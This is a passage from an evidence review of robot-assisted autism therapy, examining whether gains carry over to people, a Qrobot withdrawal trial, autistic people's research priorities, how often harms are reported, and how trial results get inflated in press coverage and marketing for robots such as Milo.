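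It would also include a withdrawal test. All the children in the robot group could start with the robot for four weeks. A randomly chosen half would then continue with it, while the other half had the same lessons with the therapist alone. A separate group would have the therapist alone from the beginning. If the robot helps because its novelty gets children started, those who lose it after four weeks should do as well as those who keep it, and both groups should do better than the children who never had one. In that case, a clinic could lend the same robot to a different family every month.

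## Do gains made with a robot carry over to people?

A boy may learn to wave back at a robot, but his parents probably hoped he would wave back at his grandmother. A therapy can look effective or useless depending on which of these researchers measure, so autism researchers have terms for how much a measured behavior differs from what the child practiced in the lessons.

### Near and far, bound and general

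A proximal outcome is a skill that the therapy taught directly. A distal outcome is something broader, such as language or everyday social life. Either kind can be context-bound, meaning researchers measure it in a situation much like the lessons, or generalised, meaning they measure it in a different one. The table gives an example of each combination for a child who learned gestures from a robot.

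| | In a situation like the lessons | In a different situation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill the robot taught (proximal) | Copies the robot's wave | Waves back at his grandmother |
| Broader skill (distal) | Starts conversations during robot sessions | Joins in a game at school |

Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues (2023), in *Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)*, used the usual rule for separating generalised outcomes from context-bound ones. They counted an outcome as generalised only if the test differed from the lessons in at least two of four features: the materials, the setting, the partner and the style of interaction. If a boy who learned to copy a robot's wave then copies a therapist's wave at the same table and in the same game, only the partner has changed, so the result is still context-bound.

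Some robot studies measure only how children behave while the robot is present. *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy* (Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues, 2022) studied 16 children who had sessions with a NAO robot at a rehabilitation centre in Kazakhstan, sometimes with a parent in the room. All 11 of its measures were taken from videos of the children with the robot, and they included smiles, words, time spent looking at the robot and how often the child pressed a forbidden button on its chest. Most parents said they had seen improvements, but the most common one was that the child kept eye contact with the robot, according to *Parental involvement in robot-mediated intervention* (Piccolo, De Domenico and colleagues, 2024).

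*Beyond intervention into daily life* points out that to show transfer, researchers need to measure the taught skill at least twice, once in the lessons and once elsewhere. If a boy who was taught to wave ignores his grandmother's wave, he may have learned the skill but not thought to use it with her, in which case a therapist would have him practise in more places. Or he may never have learned it, and the therapist would change the lessons.

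### How much smaller are the gains elsewhere?

Project AIM is a pair of large meta-analyses of non-drug therapies for autistic children under eight. The first (Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues, 2019) combined 1,615 effects from 130 groups of children, and the 2023 update covers 252 studies with 13,304 participants. Both found smaller effects on skills beyond those the therapy taught (distal outcomes) than on the taught skills themselves (proximal outcomes). Both also found smaller effects on behaviour that carried over to other situations (generalised outcomes) than on behaviour tied to the therapy setting (context-bound outcomes). In the update, the first gap was 0.15 standard deviations and the second was 0.27.

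A gap of 0.27 is large in a field where a typical benefit is about 0.35. If a robot therapy had an effect of 0.35 during the sessions and the effect were 0.27 smaller elsewhere, 0.08 would remain. A trial would need almost 2,500 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The gap for distal outcomes arises partly because broad tests dilute a gain in a single skill. Suppose a test adds up ten social skills, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. The total has a standard deviation of √55, or about 7.4. If a therapy raises one skill by half a standard deviation and leaves the other nine unchanged, the total rises by only 0.5/7.4, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The score would barely change even if the child used the improved skill everywhere.

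This can't explain why the same skill improves less in a new place. But the gap of 0.27 comes from comparing different outcomes, often in different studies, so other differences between them could contribute. For example, a rater who watches a video of a robot session can see the robot, so the rater's hopes may influence context-bound scores more. The estimate is also an average over many kinds of therapy, and robots may do better or worse.

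Project AIM groups robots with computers and tablets as "technology-based" interventions. In randomised trials, these had an average effect of 0.33 on social communication (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.64). When Sandbank and colleagues left out ratings by parents and teachers, the technology results were no longer statistically significant. That doesn't mean the effect is zero, because part of the change comes from the loss of precision when data are left out. But they also note that most of the good evidence for technology concerns narrow skills close to what was taught.

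Therapies delivered by people have the same difficulty. Pivotal Response Treatment, the therapy in the Dutch trial, is one of a group that Project AIM calls naturalistic because they teach through play and daily routines. These therapies had an average effect of 0.35 on social communication in randomised trials. When Sandbank and colleagues counted only outcomes from assessors who did not know the child's group, the average was 0.11, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.26. Many of the excluded scores came from children interacting with their own parents, who knew about the therapy and had sometimes helped to deliver it. *Combined social communication therapy at home and in education*, the report of an English trial, describes moderate to good effects of early autism therapies close to the treatment, but much less evidence of effects in the rest of the child's life.

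Transfer sometimes happens. *From Self-Regulation to Function*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials with autistic children and young people, found an average effect of 0.25 on everyday functioning that the therapies had not directly trained, though from only a few studies. It also cites a finding that participants in social skills groups reported large gains in what they knew about social behaviour, but not in how often they put it into practice.

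### Forty families with a robot penguin

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* describes an unusually direct test of whether a robot at home helps a child interact with people. The test involved 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already been using Qrobot, a penguin-shaped talking desktop robot, for up to three months. Qrobot is an ordinary Chinese consumer product that tells stories, plays music, runs quizzes and asks children to name the feelings shown in pictures.

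The researchers randomly assigned 20 families to keep using the robot as usual and 20 to put it out of the child's sight and reach for eight weeks. No therapist took part. At the start, after four weeks and after eight, a parent or other guardian rated the child's anxiety, empathy and social motivation, meaning how much the child seeks and enjoys company. The children rated their own anxiety and took a test in which they judged people's feelings from pictures of their eyes.

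| Measure | Source | Kept robot: start → week 8 | Lost robot: start → week 8 | Difference at week 8, *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Parent | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 | −0.92 (−1.59 to −0.24) |
| Anxiety | Child | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 | −2.30 (−3.13 to −1.47) |
| Social motivation | Parent | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 | −1.75 (−2.51 to −0.99) |
| Reading emotions from eyes | Child's test | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 | −1.08 (−1.77 to −0.39) |
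| Empathy | Parent | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 | −0.90 (−1.57 to −0.22) |

A negative difference means that the children who kept the robot had lower scores. They were less anxious, but they also scored lower on social motivation, reading emotions and empathy. They gave the robot an average of 98 out of 100 for usability, so the poor social results were probably not caused by difficulty using it.

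In interviews, parents gave examples that fit these scores. One boy who kept the robot could answer its questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. Another took the robot into a corner when guests came. Among the families who had put the robot away, one mother said her daughter had covered her with a blanket and said, "Mommy, rest." Another said her son began bringing her picture books to read with him in the third week.

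### How far can we trust these results?

Parents supplied three of the five scores, and they knew whether they still had the robot. Those whose robot had just been removed may have watched more closely for signs that their child was turning to them instead. But a general liking for the robot or suspicion of it can't explain the whole pattern, because parents rated children better on anxiety with the robot and better on social motivation and empathy after its removal. They would have needed to believe that the robot both soothes children and isolates them, and many parents do believe something similar about screens.

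This problem affects the eyes test less because the children took it themselves. Practice may have raised scores, but both groups took the test equally often. However, the test uses pictures, and choosing the right emotion for a pair of eyes is much closer to Qrobot's exercises than to comforting a sister. If the children who kept the robot had learned to name emotions but could not use the skill with people, they should have done well on this test. They made no progress, which is evidence that the robot's lessons did not work and only weak evidence that the learning failed to transfer.

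The differences are large enough to raise doubt. The difference in social motivation is five times the average effect of naturalistic therapies on social communication. These are different outcomes, but it would be very surprising if putting a toy penguin in a cupboard helped a child's social life several times as much as months of work by trained therapists.

It is also odd that the children who kept the robot were the ones who changed. They had the same toy and their parents had the same instructions as before, yet their own anxiety ratings fell by 24 points, mostly in the first four weeks. If the robot had already been calming them before the trial, we would expect their scores to stay level and the scores of the children who lost it to rise. The opposite happened. The robot's benefit may still have been building up, or joining a study may have encouraged these families to use it more.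 The researchers can't check this because the robot kept no record of its use. Parents in 16 of the 19 families who kept it and stayed in the analysis reported using it daily or almost daily, but nobody knows for how long or for what.

The usability score is doubtful. The questionnaire has ten statements written for adults, including one about whether the system's functions are "well integrated". Half are unfavourable, so a child who strongly agreed with everything would score 50. Children as young as five could average 98 only by strongly agreeing with the favourable statements and strongly disagreeing with the unfavourable ones. They probably had a lot of help, or their answers reflect what the adults expected. The score also measures how easy the robot is to use, not how engaged the children were. The evidence for high engagement comes from parents' accounts.

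The trial's analysis included only 37 children, 19 who kept the robot and 18 who lost it. Those who lost it had a longer history of autism on average, 21 months versus 15, and may have had more therapy. Adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

A second account of the trial, *Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026), makes the main result less certain. It reports that 44 children enrolled and 40 finished, 21 of them without the robot. Its results for the eyes test and the children's own anxiety ratings match those in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*. But it gives the final social motivation score of the children who lost the robot as 37.2 instead of 41.2, which reduces the difference from 1.75 standard deviations to about 1.3. Its test statistic for this result fits a group of 18, not 21. It also cites a 1995 paper on motivation in sport as the source of the social motivation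 questionnaire. The sport scale has the same initials, so this may just be a mistake in the references, but it leaves some doubt about which questionnaire the parents filled in.

Either version of the social motivation result favours removing the robot. Biased ratings could easily have exaggerated the difference, or even created it. They are less likely to have hidden a large social benefit from keeping the robot, because the results of the children's own test were in the same direction as the parents' ratings. So the trial is fairly good evidence that an off-the-shelf robot, used at home without a plan, does not make autistic children much more sociable within two months. It is much weaker evidence that such a robot makes them less sociable.

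### Is there a comfort trap?

The researchers suggest that the children who kept the robot fell into a "comfort trap". A robot is always available and, unlike a person, is predictable and expects nothing in return. Those qualities calm a child, but they may also give him less reason to practise being with people, which could hold him back.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, and *Engagement Is Not Transfer* presents it as one. The trial did not measure how well the children coped with uncertainty or how much time they spent with people. It shows at most that lower anxiety and lower social scores occurred in the same group, not that the comfort caused the social difference.

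More time with parents is a simpler explanation. Of the 18 families in the analysis who put the robot away, 11 reported more shared activities, such as reading and playing outdoors. A child whose mother starts reading to him every evening may well become keener on company, whether or not the robot had been keeping him from people. Nine of the 18 reported more television or tablet use, so the time freed up by putting the robot away did not all go to people.

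It may not matter which explanation is right to a family deciding whether to put the robot away. If parents naturally use that time for picture books, the child benefits either way. It matters a great deal to a designer, because a more soothing robot will do more harm if comfort itself is the problem, but a robot that children use for 20 minutes a day might do no harm if the problem is lost time with parents.

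The trial's own data could be used for a first check of the comfort trap. If it is real, the children whose anxiety fell most while they kept the robot should tend to be those whose social motivation fell most. With only 19 children this would be a rough test, but finding no such link would count against the idea. A larger trial could give every family the same amount of shared reading, with or without the robot in the home. If the children without the robot still gained more, extra time with parents could not be the whole explanation.

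### Taking the robot away as a test

Meng and colleagues call their method the Withdrawal Test and recommend it for other products that people use habitually. One advantage is that everyone in the trial has already accepted the product, so the results don't depend on persuading reluctant families to try it, and some of the novelty has worn off. The test also addresses whether people who have the product should keep using it, which ordinary trials of new users don't.

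As in single-case experiments, how to interpret the results depends on the robot's purpose. If it is meant to comfort children, those who lose it should become more anxious than those who keep it. But if it is meant to teach them, taking it away after the lessons should make no difference to how well they do.

Equal scores would still not prove that a robot had taught anything, because two groups of children who had learned nothing from it would also score equally. To tell whether children gained a lasting skill, researchers need a third group that never had the robot, and the Qrobot trial did not have one.

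This gap makes even the trial's main result ambiguous. Children may have recovered because the robot was no longer discouraging them from seeking company. If so, children who had never owned one should score about as well as those who lost it. Alternatively, the robot may have taught children something about emotions that they began to use with people only when they no longer had the robot to talk to. In that case, children who had never owned one should score lower than those who lost it. Parents should not buy the robot if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, they should buy it and put it away after three months.

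A comparison group that gives up a different device would also help. If children who give up a favourite tablet for eight weeks become just as sociable as children who give up a social robot, the robot isn't special, and the gain probably comes from what families do instead of using the device. The researchers could tell all the parents that the study was about taking a break from a device, which would make their expectations more alike.

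Removing a product can also cause harm. The researchers told parents to watch for lasting distress, such as disturbed sleep, and let families pause the trial if it occurred. Parents often said their children settled after a short period of adjustment. One said her child asked a few times where the robot was and adapted after about a week. But two of the three children missing from the analysis were in the group that lost the robot. If either family dropped out because the child was too upset, the trial makes removal look easier than it was. Losing a robot might also be much harder for a child who has relied on it for three years than it was for these children, who had it for at most three months.

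### Designing for people outside the session

If transfer does not happen by itself, a robot could be built to encourage it. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* proposes games that need a parent or sibling to complete, tasks such as asking someone how they feel today, and sessions that get shorter over time. The researchers could not test these ideas because Qrobot is a commercial product they could not alter. The 2018 home study is somewhat encouraging, because its games involved the caregiver and the children's joint attention improved. But few studies have used a robot mainly to steer children towards other people.

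Having a parent in the room may not be enough to help. Amirova and colleagues found no clear overall difference between sessions with and without parents, but they gave parents no particular role, and some parents only watched. They also measured only what happened in the sessions, while the main reason to involve parents is that they are with the child afterwards. Piccolo and colleagues started from the view that involving parents helps skills carry over, but found only ten studies of robot sessions that included parents, only five of them with autistic children.

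### Is comfort enough?

Many autistic children have a lot of anxiety, and a robot that eases it can be useful without teaching social skills, just as a favourite blanket can. One mother in the Qrobot trial said that her son used to cry and scream for more than half an hour when something upset him, and now calmed down in about 20 minutes. If the robot caused this change, it was worth having even if he learned nothing from it. A therapy sold as a way to teach social skills should still be judged on whether it teaches them.

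However, a lower anxiety score does not always mean that a child copes better. A boy who is afraid of visitors and takes his robot into a corner whenever they come will be frightened less often. His mother can truthfully report that he is less anxious, but he may be just as afraid of visitors as before. Avoiding them brings quick relief but also removes the chance to learn that they are harmless. If this happened in the Qrobot trial, avoidance would explain the fall in both anxiety and social motivation. Researchers could find out by seeing how children cope with a visitor when the robot is out of reach. A claim that a robot comforts children may therefore also need a test of whether the benefit carries over to people.

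Comfort also has to be worth what it displaces. Sandbank and colleagues recommend judging autism therapies by a framework from Australia's national guideline, under which a support should be plausible, practical, desirable and "defensible". A support is defensible if its benefits outweigh the effort and the lost opportunities, and if the child will look back on it favourably. A robot that calms a child for ten minutes after school could easily meet that standard. One that replaces most of his conversations with his family would have to bring a great deal of relief to justify the loss, even leaving aside the dispute over which social skills an autistic child should be asked to learn.

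The Qrobot researchers suggest that a robot could start a calming routine, such as slow breathing, and a parent could then take over. A trial could compare this with unlimited access to the robot and with a parent leading the same routine from the start. If the parent alone calmed the child just as well, the family could use the routine without the robot.

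## Who decided what counted as a benefit or a harm?

Suppose a boy flaps his hands when he is excited and looks at the floor when people talk to him. After three months of therapy, he keeps his hands still and looks people in the face. His SRS score improves because the questionnaire asks about eye contact and repetitive movements, and a blinded clinician also records progress on the ADOS-2. His scores would be the same whether he now finds people easier to be with or has learned to put up with something unpleasant.

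### Eye contact and repetitive movements

*Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues, 2024) says that eye contact training is the most common use of autism robots, and that many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable or even painful. *Involvement of Autistic Adults in the Participatory Design of Technology* (Maye and Brodersen Hansen, 2025) explains that repetitive movements such as rocking and fidgeting, often called stimming, can help autistic people regulate their emotions. Teaching an autistic child to sit still may therefore take away their way of calming down.

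Few people would object to helping a child who bangs his head against a wall, but people disagree about whether to reduce harmless behaviour. Behaviorist Book Club's *Conceptualizing and measuring 'problem behavior' in early intervention autism research* summarises a review of 102 studies that tried to reduce some behaviour in young autistic children. Most of the studies did not define the behaviour or give a reason for reducing it.

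Critics worry that such training rewards masking, which means hiding autistic behaviour to pass as non-autistic. Hundt and colleagues cite evidence that masking damages mental health. They conclude that most robot studies should not encourage masking, which they think eye contact training does.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Research on the harms of masking mainly concerns adults who hide their traits in everyday life, and it doesn't show that a few hours with a robot make a child mask or harm the child later. Finding out would require following children for years. But researchers could already ask children who can answer whether eye contact bothers them. They could also choose outcomes that are easier to defend, such as whether a child follows a pointing finger. A girl who looks where her father points learns what he is talking about, and she can do this without looking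 him in the eye.

The choice of outcome can also make a harm count as a benefit. Dawson and Fletcher-Watson (2021) argue in *When autism researchers disregard harms* that when a therapy aims to remove every sign of autism, researchers interpret the loss of a child's autistic interests and strengths as success. For example, a girl's score may improve when she stops talking about trains, even if trains were what she and her only friend talked about.

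In the eight-week trial by Srinivasan and colleagues, children who played with robots showed fewer sensory behaviours in the late sessions than children who did tabletop activities, but more "negative affect", according to Robinson and colleagues. A team that had measured only sensory behaviours could have reported a success. The result for negative affect is hard to interpret because, as *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy* explains, the measure included looking away and other off-task behaviour as well as distress, so the children may have been bored.

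### The double empathy problem

Social skills training usually treats misunderstanding as the result of the autistic person's lack of skill. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that when two people experience the world very differently, each has trouble understanding the other. He called this the double empathy problem. For example, an autistic woman may miss a colleague's hint, and the colleague may mistake her direct answer for rudeness.

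Hundt and colleagues cite experiments in which autistic people communicated well with each other, as non-autistic people did, and problems arose mainly in mixed groups. If autistic people simply lacked social skill, conversations between two autistic people should have gone worst. Hundt and colleagues also cite a study in which non-autistic people were less willing to interact with autistic people after only a brief impression of them.

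A robot that trains only the autistic child works on half the problem. If his classmates decide within seconds that they don't want to play with him, better turn-taking may not get him into the game. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) recommends technology that would "flip the burden" by teaching non-autistic people to communicate with autistic people. She notes that roboticists have done little work of this kind.

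Training non-autistic people is not easy either, because they apparently also have trouble applying what they learn to new situations. Rizvi describes a pilot of a half-hour online course for 19 employees of an American technology firm. Afterwards, all of them could name the things that make video calls stressful for autistic colleagues, but only 11 could recognise them in a new imaginary conversation. The pilot had no control group, and the participants had volunteered through an autism inclusion group, so other employees might do worse.

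Milton's argument is most convincing for conversations between two people who can express themselves. A four-year-old who can't tell anyone that his ear hurts needs a way to communicate, however well his classmates understand autism. But part of the solution may be for his parents to learn to read his signals, or to give him pictures to point to.

The argument also suggests that it would be better to measure whether the child and the other person understood each other than to measure eye contact. Researchers could train the autistic child in some school classes, the classmates in others, and both in the rest. They could then pair each autistic child with a non-autistic classmate and give them a task that they can complete only by exchanging information.

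### How many teams consulted autistic people?

UC San Diego's press release *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong* states that "nearly 90% of researchers who develop robots for autistic people didn't bother to ask" whether autistic people needed the robots. It describes a 2024 review by Rizvi, who is autistic, and colleagues, which is also a chapter of her dissertation. The press release's claim is broader than what the review measured.

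Rizvi and her colleagues searched leading robotics and computing journals and conferences for papers from 2016 to 2022. They looked at up to 50 of the most relevant results from each and kept 142 papers that were about robots and named autistic people as the intended users. Three of them read the papers and recorded what each robot was for and who had taken part at each stage. In nearly 90 per cent of the papers, autistic people had no input into the design. In 17.7 per cent, the only people consulted were therapists, carers or special education teachers. Most teams therefore involved autistic people, but usually only after somebody else had decided what the robot should do.

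Some studies may have involved consultation that their papers didn't mention. The collection also included survey articles and editorials, which may have had nothing to design. The exact percentage is therefore doubtful, but consultation at the design stage was probably still rare.

Rizvi writes that 122 of the papers reviewed, or 86 per cent, placed the burden of adapting entirely on autistic people. These are the same 122 papers that were about diagnosis and treatment, including therapy and skills training. The figure is therefore a count of papers on those subjects, whether the robot drills eye contact or teaches a child to ask for help.

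She also reports that 129 of the papers, or 93.5 per cent, treated autism as a disorder to be cured or corrected, but 129 is 93.5 per cent of 138, not 142.

### Second to last on a list of 25

Hundt and colleagues' best-known result combines two sources. They read 12 reviews of autism robots published since 2020 and concluded that the dominant aim was to make autistic people behave more like non-autistic people. They then matched this aim to "treatments and interventions" in a survey of autistic people's research priorities, where that topic ranked 24th out of 25.

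*What are the autism research priorities of autistic adults in Scotland?* (Cage, Crompton and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 225 autistic adults. They rated 25 research topics from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important), then ranked them. Autistic co-researchers helped choose the topics, none of which mentioned robots.

| Topic | Rank | Average rating | Put it in their bottom three |
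|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health and well-being | 1 | 4.69 | 1.8% |
| Language and communication | 11 | 4.32 | 1.3% |
| Autistic joy and play | 16 | 4.04 | 6.2% |
| Treatments and interventions | 24 | 2.47 | 60.9% |
| Environmental causes and risk factors | 25 | 2.56 | 66.2% |

Where robot research falls on this list depends on how one describes it. The examples given for the 24th topic were applied behaviour analysis and social skills training, so research on a robot that rewards eye contact clearly belongs there. But research on a robot that helps a minimally speaking child ask for a drink could count as research on language and communication, which participants rated far higher.

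The participants were also unlike many of the children in robot studies. Of the 195 who gave their education, 133 had a university degree, and only six people answered with a supporter's help. Opinions varied more on treatments than on any other topic, so a minority did think them important. People can also give treatments a low priority for research and still want therapy, as a father might if he wants more research on mental health but also wants speech therapy for his daughter.

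Even with these limits, roboticists can't assume that autistic people want what the robots teach if most autistic adults who can answer a survey rank treatments near the bottom.

### What parents and autistic adults ask for

Parents often have different priorities from autistic adults. In the British study *What should autism research focus upon?*, family members, practitioners and researchers prioritised treatments, but autistic adults did not. *Autism community priorities in diverse low-resource settings* surveyed India's autism community and found that speech and language therapy ranked first among interventions.

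This disagreement is hard to settle by asking who knows best. A mother knows her son and takes care of him every day. An autistic adult may remember what it was like to be a child in therapy. But an autistic adult who speaks fluently may have had a very different childhood from a boy who doesn't speak. *Communication Research Priorities for Autism Research* warns that the experiences of speaking and non-speaking autistic people can contrast. None of these adults can be sure what a particular four-year-old would choose.

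In *Differences in Spontaneous Interactions of Autistic Children*, several children turned to the adult to share their enjoyment of a robot or to draw attention to it. Their reactions are some evidence that autistic children do more than put up with robots. But a child can enjoy a robot without agreeing to what it is supposed to teach.

Adults can say more about what they want. *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (Zohar, Benhamou and Laban, 2026) describes a 90-minute online session with five autistic men aged 18 to 52. They wanted a private partner to rehearse with, for example before a meeting with a government official, rather than a companion. One said, "The robot should teach us to live without it." They also wanted it to argue with them, because a chatbot that always agrees is poor practice for talking to people.

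The group's list of topics for feedback included eye contact, which complicates the case against training it. A man who wants to practise eye contact before a job interview has chosen the goal and can stop when he likes, unlike a four-year-old whose therapist rewards him for looking up. The participants also suggested that users state their own goal before each session. Trials with adults and older children could similarly let each participant choose an outcome before randomisation and have a blinded rater score it afterwards.

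Five men from one community network can't represent autistic adults, and they were discussing a robot that did not exist yet. Projects like this are still rare. Maye and Brodersen Hansen searched for technology projects from 2010 to 2023 that involved autistic adults in design, and found 11 that met their criteria.

### How often did researchers look for harm?

An adverse event is any physical or psychological distress during a study, whatever the cause. An adverse event that the therapy could reasonably have caused is also an adverse effect. In The Transmitter's *Errors of omission*, Kristen Bottema-Beutel and colleagues give a fever as an example of an adverse event, and an arm broken on a play structure during a session as an example of an adverse effect. They reserve "harm" for lasting damage, such as a fear of a toy used in therapy that persists for years.

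Bottema-Beutel and colleagues examined 150 studies of non-drug therapies for young autistic children. Only 11 mentioned adverse events, and none described a systematic way of looking for them. In a later count of 289 reports, *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science* (2025), LaPoint, Klein and colleagues found that only 10 per cent mentioned adverse events and only eight described how the researchers monitored them. Both counts cover early autism therapies in general, not just those that use robots.

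When a paper doesn't mention harm, readers can't tell whether none occurred or nobody looked. A small trial may not reveal a harm even if the children are monitored carefully. If 9.5 per cent of children become seriously distressed, the chance that a group of 30 includes no such child is (1 − 0.095)³⁰, or about 5 per cent. A team that watched 30 children closely and saw no serious distress therefore could not rule out that it affects almost one child in ten.

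Bottema-Beutel and colleagues also looked for harms that researchers had recorded under other names. Of the 54 studies that explained why participants had left, 10 gave reasons that met the definition of an adverse event, 8 gave reasons that the therapy might have caused, and 12 were too vague to classify. Across the literature, they found problems including injuries, children's distress or dislike of the therapy, and stress in parents. They also counted worse scores in the treated group as possible adverse effects, which is a sensible precaution, although some treated groups in small trials will do worse by chance.

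Fletcher-Watson acknowledged that her own trial of an iPad app for autistic children was one of the studies with unrecognised harms. Well-meaning researchers can evidently miss harm when they have no procedure for finding it.

### Refusals, distress and attachment

Meeting an unfamiliar robot can distress autistic children enough that they withdraw from a study. *Supporting Autistic Children's Participation in Research Studies* lists possible reasons, including anxiety about the robot, sensory discomfort, and uncertainty about what the robot will do next. Even a scripted robot is unpredictable to a child who has just met it.

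Some teams now let children get used to the robot first, and in at least one earlier study this reduced withdrawals. This is kind to the children, but if the trial officially begins after this phase and nobody counts those who left during it, the published dropout rate covers only children who could tolerate the robot.

Leaving out children who refuse also exaggerates the benefit a clinic can expect. Suppose six in 33 children refuse a longer therapy, the same rate as in the trial with the 80-second play periods. If the therapy raises the scores of children who accept it by 0.35 standard deviations and does nothing for the others, the average benefit among all the children offered it is 0.35 × 27/33, or 0.29 standard deviations.

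A child who barely speaks can still express an opinion by pushing the robot away or leaving the table. A team that removes him from the data discards the clearest answer he can give. Hundt and colleagues recommend recording withdrawals, adverse events and children's assent, which is their own agreement as distinct from their parents' consent. The review they rated best of the 12 was produced with autistic people and noted withdrawals.

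Researchers know much less about attachment, since the children in the Qrobot withdrawal trial had owned their robot only briefly. The men in Zohar and colleagues' session worried that a training aid could become a substitute for people. Since manufacturers often stop supporting a robot within a few years, a child who depends on one may lose it with no plan in place. Researchers could at least ask families how the child is doing a month after losing the robot.

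### Who stood to gain?

A researcher has a conflict of interest when a good result would bring money or professional advancement. In autism research, the most common worry is that people test therapies they developed, and may then sell manuals or training. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues found at least one conflict in 105 of the 150 studies they examined. Only six of those 105 reports fully disclosed their conflicts. Dawson and Fletcher-Watson point out in *What conflicts of interest tell us about autism intervention research* that 23 of the 30 reports that declared no conflicts had one.

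It is less clear how much these conflicts affected the results. *Conflicts of Interest (COIs) in autism early intervention research* (Bottema-Beutel, 2021) reports larger average effects in studies with conflicts, but the differences were not statistically significant. LaPoint and colleagues cite this as "some evidence" that conflicts inflate effects. The evidence is weak because only 45 studies had no detected conflict to compare with the rest, so either bias or chance could explain the differences.

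Robot researchers often have a similar conflict, because the people who build a robot or write its lessons are usually the first to test it. This is hard to avoid in early studies and does not imply dishonesty, but it matters a great deal when recording harm, which often depends on judgement. If a child cries halfway through a session, somebody has to decide whether the robot upset him or he was just tired. Someone who spent three years building the robot will be tempted to blame tiredness. LaPoint and colleagues want journals to require every trial to name an independent oversight body, which could review such decisions.

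## How do study results become product claims, and what proof does the law ask for?

Few parents or head teachers read trial reports. They learn about the results from news stories and product pages. By then, several people have shortened the results, and each can easily leave out a qualification.

### From "equivalent" to "actually working"

DREAM's two trials found that robot-assisted therapy did about as well as standard treatment, but without an untreated group, they couldn't show whether either treatment helped. The researchers acknowledge this gap, but not in the abstract, which is all many people read. In the abstract, David and colleagues conclude that the trials add credibility to "the beneficial role that social robots can play in autism therapy".

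The journal's publisher kept the comparison in its news release, calling the robot "as effective as" conventional therapy and mentioning that a human therapist supervised the sessions. Byford went further in a summary above the release, writing that robot-assisted therapy "was able to improve autism symptoms" just as well as conventional treatment. The trials had no untreated group, so they could not establish that the robot-assisted therapy improved symptoms.

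HealthDay opened its story with "Social robots are efficacious and effective for children with autism". An efficacy trial tests a treatment under controlled conditions, and an effectiveness trial tests it in everyday ones. David and colleagues ran one of each, and HealthDay reported the names of the two designs as if they were findings. The comparison with standard treatment came later in the story.

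EMJ's *Robot-Based Therapy for Autism Shows Promise*, written for doctors, added that robots had matched traditional therapy "while using fewer sessions". The second trial had five sessions and the first had 12, but the trials involved different children and set-ups, and neither tested whether five sessions with a robot were as good as 12 without one.

*Robots are teaching autistic children social skills* (Hille, 2026) was written for The Baltimore Sun and reprinted by The Star. It is the most careful of these stories, but it has the most confident headline, which in full adds "and it's actually working". Near the end, Hille reports that no group went without therapy. Hille also mentions that children in the second trial imitated better when facing a robot than when facing a person, which is a reason to doubt that the skill had carried over to people.

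Journalists dropped qualifications, but the abstract had already left out the most important one, that there was no untreated group. Including it would have informed every reporter who worked from the abstract. David was more cautious in a statement quoted by Năstase (2026) in *UBB researchers show how to use robots in therapy for autistic children*, saying that the robot does not replace the therapist and "could become a tool". But David also argued that a robot's appeal matters most in therapy lasting months or years, far longer than either trial.

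### Milo and the engagement figures

RoboKind, a company in Dallas, sells schools a two-foot humanoid robot called Milo, with lessons on greetings, conversations and reading emotions. The company promises that children will learn social skills and use them with people. The best-known evidence is a set of early results from nine children aged 5 to 14, which Pamela Rollins, a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, presented at a 2015 press conference (Science & Enterprise, *Robot for Reaching Children With Autism Demonstrated*, 2015).

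In the study, children with better social skills engaged with Milo 88 per cent of the time when the robot led and 81 per cent when the children led. For the other children, the figures were 68 and 65 per cent. Without Milo, all the children engaged with student therapists only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, a child would attend to the therapist for less than a minute in half an hour, and it is hard to see how ordinary therapy could work. The low figure may reflect how the team defined engagement, or what the student therapists were doing, more than it reflects therapists in general.

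The numbers changed as others repeated them. *RoboKind Changes the Lives of Students on the Autism Spectrum Nationwide*, a company announcement published by Tech & Learning, said Milo had "proven effectiveness" in engaging learners, at 70 per cent compared with 3 per cent for "traditional therapy". *Robots Revolutionizing Autism Therapy* (Crowe, 2016) gave 70 to 80 per cent compared with 3 to 10 per cent. Abrams, writing for an engineering society, gave 85 per cent compared with 3 per cent. The 85 per cent figure is close to the average for the more socially able children alone.

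Rollins linked attention to benefit by saying that "children who are more engaged learn better," according to eSchool News (2015), which also reports that RoboKind contributed to her research funding. DREAM's clinic trial later found more engagement without more learning. Callier Center's *Robots4Autism* quotes Rollins naming the right goal, which is for children to take the lessons "into the real world" and interact with humans, but the engagement figures can't show whether they did.

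A stronger claim came from South Carolina, where 15 school districts tried Milo. A state education official said that 90 per cent of the pupils had mastered the lessons and applied them with other people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Robot teaches emotional, communication skills during autism therapy in schools*. If true, the pupils were using their skills outside the lessons, which most robot studies failed to measure. But the claim needs a comparison group and an account of how anyone checked what the children did outside lessons. A teacher or therapist was also present at every session and may deserve much of the credit. Altogether Autism, a New Zealand information service, wrote when Milo was new that nobody yet knew whether children used the skills outside the sessions.

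Schools kept buying Milo. A presentation that RoboKind (2025) submitted to North Dakota's legislature listed 37 Indiana school districts and quoted delighted teachers, one of whom said that Milo could reach pupils "at a level that I cannot as an adult". Teachers' impressions matter, but someone who has championed an expensive purchase is not a blinded rater. Independent studies can have this problem too. Under the terms in Indiana University's *TECH for Autism MOU*, school staff filled in questionnaires and gave an interview about using Milo, and the district kept the robot.

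### Moxie's 71 per cent

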